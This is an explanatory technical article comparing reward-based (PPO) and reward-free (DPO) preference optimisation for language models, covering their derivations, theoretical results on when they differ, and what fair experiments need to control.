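# Comparing reward-based and reward-free preference optimisation fairly on dialogue and code benchmarks

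## How reward-based and reward-free training work

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has had some training on example answers. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses of the better kind. The two main families of methods are reward-based and reward-free. A reward-based method first uses the judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A reward-free method trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model. The best-known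 example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

By early 2024 both families had strong results, which seemed to conflict. The best-known products used PPO. OpenAI's post introducing ChatGPT (2022) describes a reward model built from trainers' rankings and several rounds of PPO against it, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) lists Anthropic's Claude as another product that used PPO. But DPO models often led academic leaderboards. For example, *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes how Mistral AI trained its open-weights model Mixtral with fine-tuning followed by DPO. It reports a score of 8.30 on MT-Bench, a dialogue test marked by GPT-4, which was the best of any open-weights model in December 2023. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, Mixtral had a rating of 1121, against 1117 for both Claude 2.1 and the best version of GPT-3.5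 Turbo.

This is weak evidence about training methods. A gap of 4 rating points predicts that users prefer Mixtral in about 50.6% of votes, and the models also differ in size, pretraining data, preference data and much else. In *Lecture 6* of a course on preference training, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to publicly reproduce PPO pipelines and most open "aligned" models had gone through no preference training. Some of DPO's lead among open models may simply reflect how few academic groups had a working PPO model to enter. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an Interconnects newsletter post from early in the debate, Lambert judged most of the evidence inconclusive and asked for more direct comparisons, with shared code and detailed parameters.

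### Examples, pairs and the reward model

Reward-based and reward-free training start from the same materials. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT training method, which OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes to the data collection. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to give high probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers. The result is the SFT model.

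The second stage collects preferences. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so any usable account of their choices has to be probabilistic.

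The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 tool from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the gap between two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, fixes the chance that a labeller prefers the first response to the second:

$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

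To build a reward model $r_\phi$, Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Write $r_w$ for the score of the preferred response in a pair and $r_l$ for the score of the dispreferred one. The team then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response in each pair scores well above the other. The result is a rough instrument. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

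### The objective that both methods share

A model that chases a rough score without limit will find responses that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore pays for reward and charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The model in training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is written $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence between them is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The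 coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

PPO and DPO are two ways of solving this same problem, which makes the disagreement between published comparisons more puzzling.

### PPO, round by round

A response is a string of discrete tokens, so ordinary backpropagation cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights. PPO instead samples responses and learns from their rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. One round of PPO has four steps.

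First, the model generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no human labels because the reward model scores the responses. InstructGPT used 31,000 such prompts.

In the second step, the reward model gives each complete response a single score, which the training code assigns to the last token. At every token $y_t$, the code also subtracts $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of that token's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference policy. The sum of these subtracted terms over a response estimates the KL penalty.

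The third step works out which tokens deserve the credit. A second network, the critic, predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token. The surprise at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, the token has raised the expected reward by 0.3. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ sums these changes from token $t$ onward, giving later ones less weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate depends heavily on the critic, which may be wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it equals the reward collected minus the critic's prediction, which is unbiased but noisy. Subtracting the prediction reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction. The critic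 trains alongside the model by regression on the rewards received, and Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs with the reward model's weights.

Fourth, the model's weights move. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the batch. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

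with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 brings the ratio to 1.2, and beyond that point the objective stops rewarding any further increase. A token with a negative advantage gets the same treatment at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the full loss still counts. Because of these limits PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch before it discards the batch and samples again.

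The limits affect performance considerably. Schulman and colleagues tested them on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.70 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the model moves during training. Clipping keeps it close to its state at the start of the current round, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the frozen SFT model throughout. This setup also uses a lot of memory. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) count four networks in memory at once: the model, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

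### Deriving DPO

The shared objective has an exact solution that anyone can write down, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use it. Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. With the prompt fixed, the notation can drop it, so that $\pi(y)$ is short for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. Writing the KL divergence out as an average gives

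$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and lets the reward slip inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ repairs that, at the cost of an extra term $-\log Z$ that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

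$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^2$, about 7.4.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z$ runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different responses of just 20 tokens. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

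$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The intractable term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices that contains no reward function at all, only the probabilities of the two responses under two language models. Put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a response. Fitting the prediction to the data by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

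$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but with a log-ratio in place of the score, and takes about four lines of code. Training needs no sampling and no critic. The reference policy's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them.

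Each gradient step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger weight when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose the two responses in a pair have the following log-probabilities (invented, in natural logarithms) partway through training.

| Response | Reference policy | Model in training | Log-ratio |
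|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, $y_w$ | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 |
| Dispreferred, $y_l$ | −38.0 | −39.0 | −1.0 |

The difference between the log-ratios is 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model's implied chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(0.1 \times 3.0) = \sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. This is down from $\log 2 = 0.693$ at the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-probabilities would give a loss of 0.201. A larger $\beta$ makes a small departure from the reference policy count as a large reward gap, so the gradient shrinks sooner and the model stays closer to the reference policy.

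In the table, the pair counts as correctly ordered under the loss, yet the model is still about 2.7 times more likely to produce the dispreferred response (−39 against −40). This is because the loss measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy, not which response is more likely. Training can also make the preferred response less likely. If the model's values were −43.0 and −42.0 instead, the log-ratios would be −1.0 and −4.0, the difference would still be 3.0, and the loss would still be 0.554, but the preferred response would be less likely than it was before training. The lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair, which the data don't cover. Lambert points to a training run of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo in which the margin between the two responses widened while the preferred response's probability could still drift down.

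### What "reward-free" means, and the methods in between

The label "reward-free" is a little misleading. DPO has no separate reward model, but it defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which anyone with both language models can use to score a new response. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this form loses no generality, because for every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by an amount depending on the prompt. "Reward-based" is a broad label, since the reward can come from a learned model or another source. For code, a program can run the response against a set of tests and return 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

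Both reward-based and reward-free training can be online or offline. Online training uses responses sampled from the model as it changes, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. PPO is online, and DPO in its original form is offline, often with data from a different model. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's public set of 170,000 conversations, whose responses came from an unidentified language model, so they first had to fine-tune a model on the preferred responses to obtain a reference policy.

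However, DPO can also train on new data. In iterative DPO, developers sample responses from the current model, label them using a reward model or a set of tests, run DPO on the new pairs, and repeat. Online DPO, as Lambert describes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, shortens this cycle so that labelling happens during training. Both variants keep the DPO loss but may bring back the explicit reward model that DPO was meant to remove, so the label "reward-free" fits them poorly. OpenAI's PPO pipeline for ChatGPT also went through several iterations of data collection and training, so repetition is not unique to DPO.

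Some reward-based methods related to PPO are simpler. REINFORCE, from 1992, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by its reward and needs no critic, but its updates are noisy. A common way to reduce this noise is to sample several responses to each prompt and subtract the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the same idea inside PPO's clipped update. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues note that every token in a response then receives the same advantage, whereas PPO's critic can give different tokens different credit.

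### What changes together

Replacing PPO with ordinary offline DPO changes at least five things at once.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Separate reward model, trained first | Implicit in the language model |
| Responses | Fresh samples from the current model | Fixed pairs, often from another model |
| Prompts | Can include prompts without labels | Only prompts with labelled pairs |
| Critic | Yes | No |
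| Loss | Clipped objective on each token | Classification of whole responses in pairs |

A raw comparison of the two methods cannot show which of their differences caused a gap in results. In the summarisation test in the DPO paper, both methods started from the same SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled posts, which ought to have helped it. The four-point gap could still come from errors in the reward model, from the critic, from the loss, or from how well PPO's many hyperparameters were tuned.

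In another experiment in the same paper, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could give PPO that reward instead of a learned approximation. DPO still achieved more reward at the same KL divergence, and errors in a reward model cannot explain that gap. Since both methods aim at the same optimum, PPO must have failed to reach the best solution to its own objective. The experiment does not show whether the algorithm or its settings caused this.

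## What proofs say about when the two methods should differ

Researchers can set aside the question of settings by assuming that PPO and DPO each reach the best solution to their own objective, then working out whether those solutions still differ. They have published several such proofs since 2023, and the results vary with the assumptions about the reference policy, model capacity and amount of data.

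### A theorem against DPO

Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compares two sets of policies. The PPO set contains every policy that can result from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset as closely as possible and then maximising the KL-penalised objective exactly. PPO here means the ideal outcome of reward-based training, not the algorithm with its clipping and critic. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. The theorem states that the DPO set contains every policy in the PPO set and some others. DPO would then have all of PPO's possible failures and some additional ones.

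The first half of the proof uses DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss applied to this reward, so no policy can have a lower DPO loss than the best reward model's loss. The second half uses the optimal policy for the best reward model. This policy's implicit reward differs from that model's reward only by a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and every PPO solution reaches it.

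A counterexample shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss even though PPO cannot arrive at it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained model gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although 90% of the time it produces $y_3$, a response that nobody has judged. PPO cannot arrive at this policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a weight, which leaves the probability of $y_3$ at zero.

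### What happens when every response is possible

The counterexample depends entirely on that zero probability. A language model never assigns zero probability to a finite response, because its softmax exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total, which gives every token a positive probability.

Let $\pi$ be any policy that minimises the DPO loss, and assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The implicit reward of $\pi$ fits the data as well as any reward model can. The optimal policy for that reward is $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which is $\pi$ itself. So $\pi$ is also a PPO solution, and DPO and PPO have the same set of solutions. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) contains a lemma to the same effect, which requires that a best-fitting reward exists and that every policy is optimal for some reward.

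The single pair in the counterexample fails the first of these requirements. Widening the reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ always lowers the loss further, so no finite reward is best and no softmax policy reaches zero loss. In a cleaner example, the labellers disagree, preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ in 75% of comparisons, and $\beta = 1$. The best-fitting reward gap is then $\log 3$, about 1.10, and the following two policies both reach the lowest possible DPO loss, 0.562.

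| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Policy A | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Reward that makes A optimal | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Policy B | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| Reward that makes B optimal | −1.79 | −2.89 | 2.20 |

Both rewards have the required gap of 1.10 between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so they fit the preference data equally well. A reward model could learn either one, and exact PPO would then produce policy A or policy B. The strict inclusion in Theorem 4.1 does not hold for softmax models when the reward model is flexible enough. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO can return an infinitely bad policy, using a similar three-response construction that also relies on a reference policy that never produces the third response.

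A weaker argument against DPO still holds. The preference pairs leave $y_3$ unconstrained under both methods. With PPO, the reward model extrapolates a score for $y_3$ from the responses it has seen. The language model sometimes samples $y_3$, and the KL penalty discourages any increase in its probability that the score does not justify. But DPO never samples $y_3$, so that response's probability is a by-product of the updates to $y_1$ and $y_2$.

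The KL penalty protects only weakly, though. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's optimal policy produces $y_3$ 90% of the time if the reward model scores it just 0.37 above $y_1$ (a predicted 59% preference for $y_3$).

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also reports a synthetic test with eight prompts, eight responses and preference pairs that cover only some of them. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The zero-probability argument cannot explain this result, because the reference policy already gave the response a probability of 0.11. The result seems more likely to depend on which solution training happens to find.

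### Where the probability goes

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the DPO problem as underspecified because each pair has two probabilities to learn and the loss imposes only one constraint on them. Real datasets make this worse because most pairs have a single label, so the preferred response always wins in the data. The fitted reward gap is then infinite, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that no finite $\beta$ can keep the policy close to the reference model. Some optimal policies for DPO give nearly all their probability to responses outside the dataset and almost none to the preferred responses in it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a coverage problem, since a policy can be optimal for DPO if it matches the ideal policy on the responses in the data, even if those include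 few of the best ones.

Measurements of training runs show some of this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses and reports that it gradually falls, so other responses gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both responses can lose probability in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, even as the margin between them improves.

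*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces the lost probability to the response that was already most likely under the model, rather than to arbitrary text. When training data come from another model, DPO often pushes down responses that were already unlikely, and the softmax concentrates the freed probability on the most likely response. Preferred responses and most unseen ones both become less likely. This failure is narrower than the counterexample suggests, and how much harm it does depends on the quality of the response that gains probability.

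### When a network is too weak

The argument that PPO and DPO have the same solutions assumes that the networks can represent any reward and any policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps those of unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It judges each policy by the objective that PPO and DPO share, calculated with the true reward behind the labellers' choices. Here, a reward model is adequate if some setting of its weights gives the true reward, and a policy network is adequate if some setting gives the optimal policy.

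| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network adequate** | PPO and DPO both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, PPO may not |
| **Policy network too weak** | PPO finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

When both networks are adequate, the two methods perform equally well, though they may reach that performance in different ways. Shi and colleagues showed that online DPO, with a particular way of sampling pairs, approximately optimises the objective the two methods share. The approximation gets worse as rewards get larger.

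A policy network that is too weak to match every preference at once has to compromise. Reward-based training finds the compromise with the highest value under the true reward. DPO finds the one that best predicts the labels, so common pairs count for more than rare ones. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the mix of pairs alone determines whether DPO improves the policy, makes it worse or leaves it unchanged, even with unlimited data. Using fresh samples does not always fix this, since Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO ends up exactly as far behind as offline DPO.

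If the reward model is too weak but the policy is not, the advantage shifts to DPO. Reward-based training passes the reward model's errors on to the policy, while DPO fits the policy to the labels directly.

The remaining case, in which neither network is expressive enough, has no general winner. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, PPO and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. However, online DPO in this analysis gets true preference labels for its new responses, which a reward model cannot supply. Shi and colleagues also constructed environments where one network is more expressive than the other. Whichever network that is, PPO wins in one environment and DPO wins in another.

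Which case describes real language models? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually the weaker one at equal size, because it has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect how well each unfinished response is likely to turn out. The optimal next-token probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(q^*/\beta)$, where $q^*$ equals the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token,

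$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{q^*(y_{\le t}, s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far and $s$ is a possible next token. The formula works backwards from the end of the response and combines the reward with the reference policy's token probabilities at every later step. A reward model doesn't need this calculation, which may be why OpenAI could train its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

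To test the cases, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a safety dataset, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and three seeds per experiment. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reward-based training beat online DPO when it used the true reward and the policy was weakened. It lost when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was weakened too. These results fit the theory, but freezing layers only makes a network weaker than it was, and nobody can check whether the full network could represent the optimal policy.

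The theory is harder to apply to experiments that others have already run. Because it allows either method to win, it can fit almost any result after the fact unless the experiment measured how good each network was. For example, Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the DPO paper's film-review experiment to a weak reward model, although DPO also won there when PPO used the true reward.

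### Learning from a limited number of pairs

With limited data, a gap can open up even between adequate networks. Shi and colleagues proved this for a task in which a response has only two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on $d$ features, of which only $k$ matter, and the two tokens together add a simple second term. After training on $n$ preference pairs, the average squared error in the learned reward differences scales as follows:

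$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

Fitting the reward model requires finding which $k$ of the $d$ features matter and by how much. There are at most $d^k$ ways to choose those features, and the data needed to tell them apart grows with the logarithm of that number, $k \log d$. DPO cannot use this sparsity, because the probability it assigns to the first token must also reflect which second tokens tend to follow and how good they are. In this construction, that extra term involves all $d$ features, so DPO has to estimate $d$ separate numbers.

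With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly one-fourteenth of the data, ignoring constants. The advantage is smaller at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. At 5%, $k \log d$ is about 345, and the reward model needs about a third of the data.

The proof that no estimator can do better than $d/n$ for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$. The fast rate for the reward model requires a search over subsets of features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. A practical alternative that penalises the total size of the weights has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is weaker than $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. So the theorem establishes an advantage only for the impractical estimator. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither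 the search nor the penalty, and would benefit only if gradient descent happened to favour sparse solutions by itself.

The experiment accompanying the theorem is more persuasive for people who train real models. Shi and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO models from the same GPT-2 checkpoint on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did, for both helpfulness-type and safety labels.

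### Why a reward model can help without adding information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the tie between equally expressive networks. It proves a version of the tie that holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, then examines why online training nevertheless tends to win in practice. This advantage is puzzling because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. The reward model summarises the preference pairs, the language model generates the new responses, and the reward model labels them, so none of these steps adds information about what people prefer.

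To isolate the gap, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout so that it could not explain any difference in results. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same pairs and had one extra layer. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO in a comparison judged by GPT-4o and run with three seeds. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same human data.

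Swamy and colleagues then looked for evidence against five explanations. One, which Tang and colleagues favoured after their online-versus-offline experiments, is that a model learns more from its own samples. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how those samples help, since the labels are only a reward model's guesses. Another is that offline training fails to keep the model near the reference policy, but their online and offline runs used the same regulariser, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap.

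Perhaps the extra samples make the optimisation easier without changing its solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large, but the win rate barely changed. They also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. When they replaced the human dataset with a narrow one, built only from the SFT model's own summaries, online training still improved on offline DPO.

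The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalise better to new kinds of response. The experiments supported this explanation, but it was incomplete. Reward models also predicted preferences better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, which didn't require such generalisation, so something else must have made them easier to learn.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that checking a response is often simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes are enough to teach someone to recognise a good route, but a policy must specify the correct turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be accurate sooner than the policy. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy from the reward model, and in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search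 among all policies.

If the theory is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking an output is no easier than generating it. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training added at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the human's text, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training added nothing on this task. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that checking summaries is fairly simple.

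These are good tests, but other explanations could predict the same results. Two-word summaries leave little room for one model to beat another. A reward model without access to the human's summary is bound to predict ROUGE-L poorly, and online training with a poor reward model should fail on almost any theory. The theory also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried, which they took as a sign that summarisation would need far more data than they had.

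### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Some more recent proofs connect DPO with GRPO, the reward-based method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, as with code tests, and that $m$ out of $G$ responses are correct. The mean reward is $m/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$. Each correct response then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$, and each incorrect one $-\sqrt{m/(G-m)}$. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average update is

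$$\frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}^{+}$ and $\bar{s}^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. The update raises correct responses and lowers incorrect ones, just as DPO's update does for a pair. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, concluded from this that GRPO is secretly DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states the relationship more precisely: both updates are weighted averages of the same pairwise differences, with positive weights.

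If GRPO works by contrasting pairs, groups of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and found that groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and about a fifth of the training time. Some losses were larger than this average. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.8% on one set of competition problems after training with groups of two, against 69.7% with groups of 16. On code, the reward curves were similar for the two group sizes.

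Small groups often provide no training signal, because a group with all correct or all incorrect responses gives no contrast. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such groups as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a response is correct and $G$ is the group size. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 82% of groups of two and 19% of groups of 16 provide no signal.

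Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, reached the opposite conclusion, proving that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Adding two worse responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, changes the first two advantages to about +1.3 and +0.4, so training now encourages the 0.6 response instead of discouraging it. DPO's treatment of a pair never depends on which other responses are present.

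The two conclusions are compatible because they use different definitions of equivalence. Wu and colleagues ask whether both methods push each pair in the same direction, and Gaikwad asks whether they give each pair the same weight. DPO's weight for a pair is $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the pair's log-ratios, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group are correct. Even if the gradients for each pair are the same, averaging them with different weights can produce updates that point in quite different directions. GRPO also samples new responses during training, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. A result about GRPO on code therefore does not carry over to offline DPO. PPO with a critic is even less like DPO. It weights each response by its own advantage and has no pairs, so Gaikwad leaves it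 out of the comparison.

### What an experiment has to control

These results identify several factors that could decide a comparison but don't show up in a win rate. The most important is the quality of the reward. An experiment should report whether PPO used a learned reward or the true one, how large the reward model was and what weights it was initialised from. It should also report how accurately the reward model and DPO's implicit reward each rank the same held-out pairs. Without those two accuracies, nobody can tell whether PPO won because of reinforcement learning or because its reward model learned more from the data. For code, tests often replace the reward model, and a fair comparison should use the same tests to label DPO's pairs.

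The number of preference pairs matters because a reward model's advantage may be largest when pairs are scarce. Their origin also matters, since DPO behaves differently when the responses come from another model. If one method trains on fresh responses, experimenters should report whether people or a reward model labelled them, because new human labels add information about preferences and labels from a reward model trained on the old pairs do not. To test the loss alone, experimenters should give both methods the same responses and labels.

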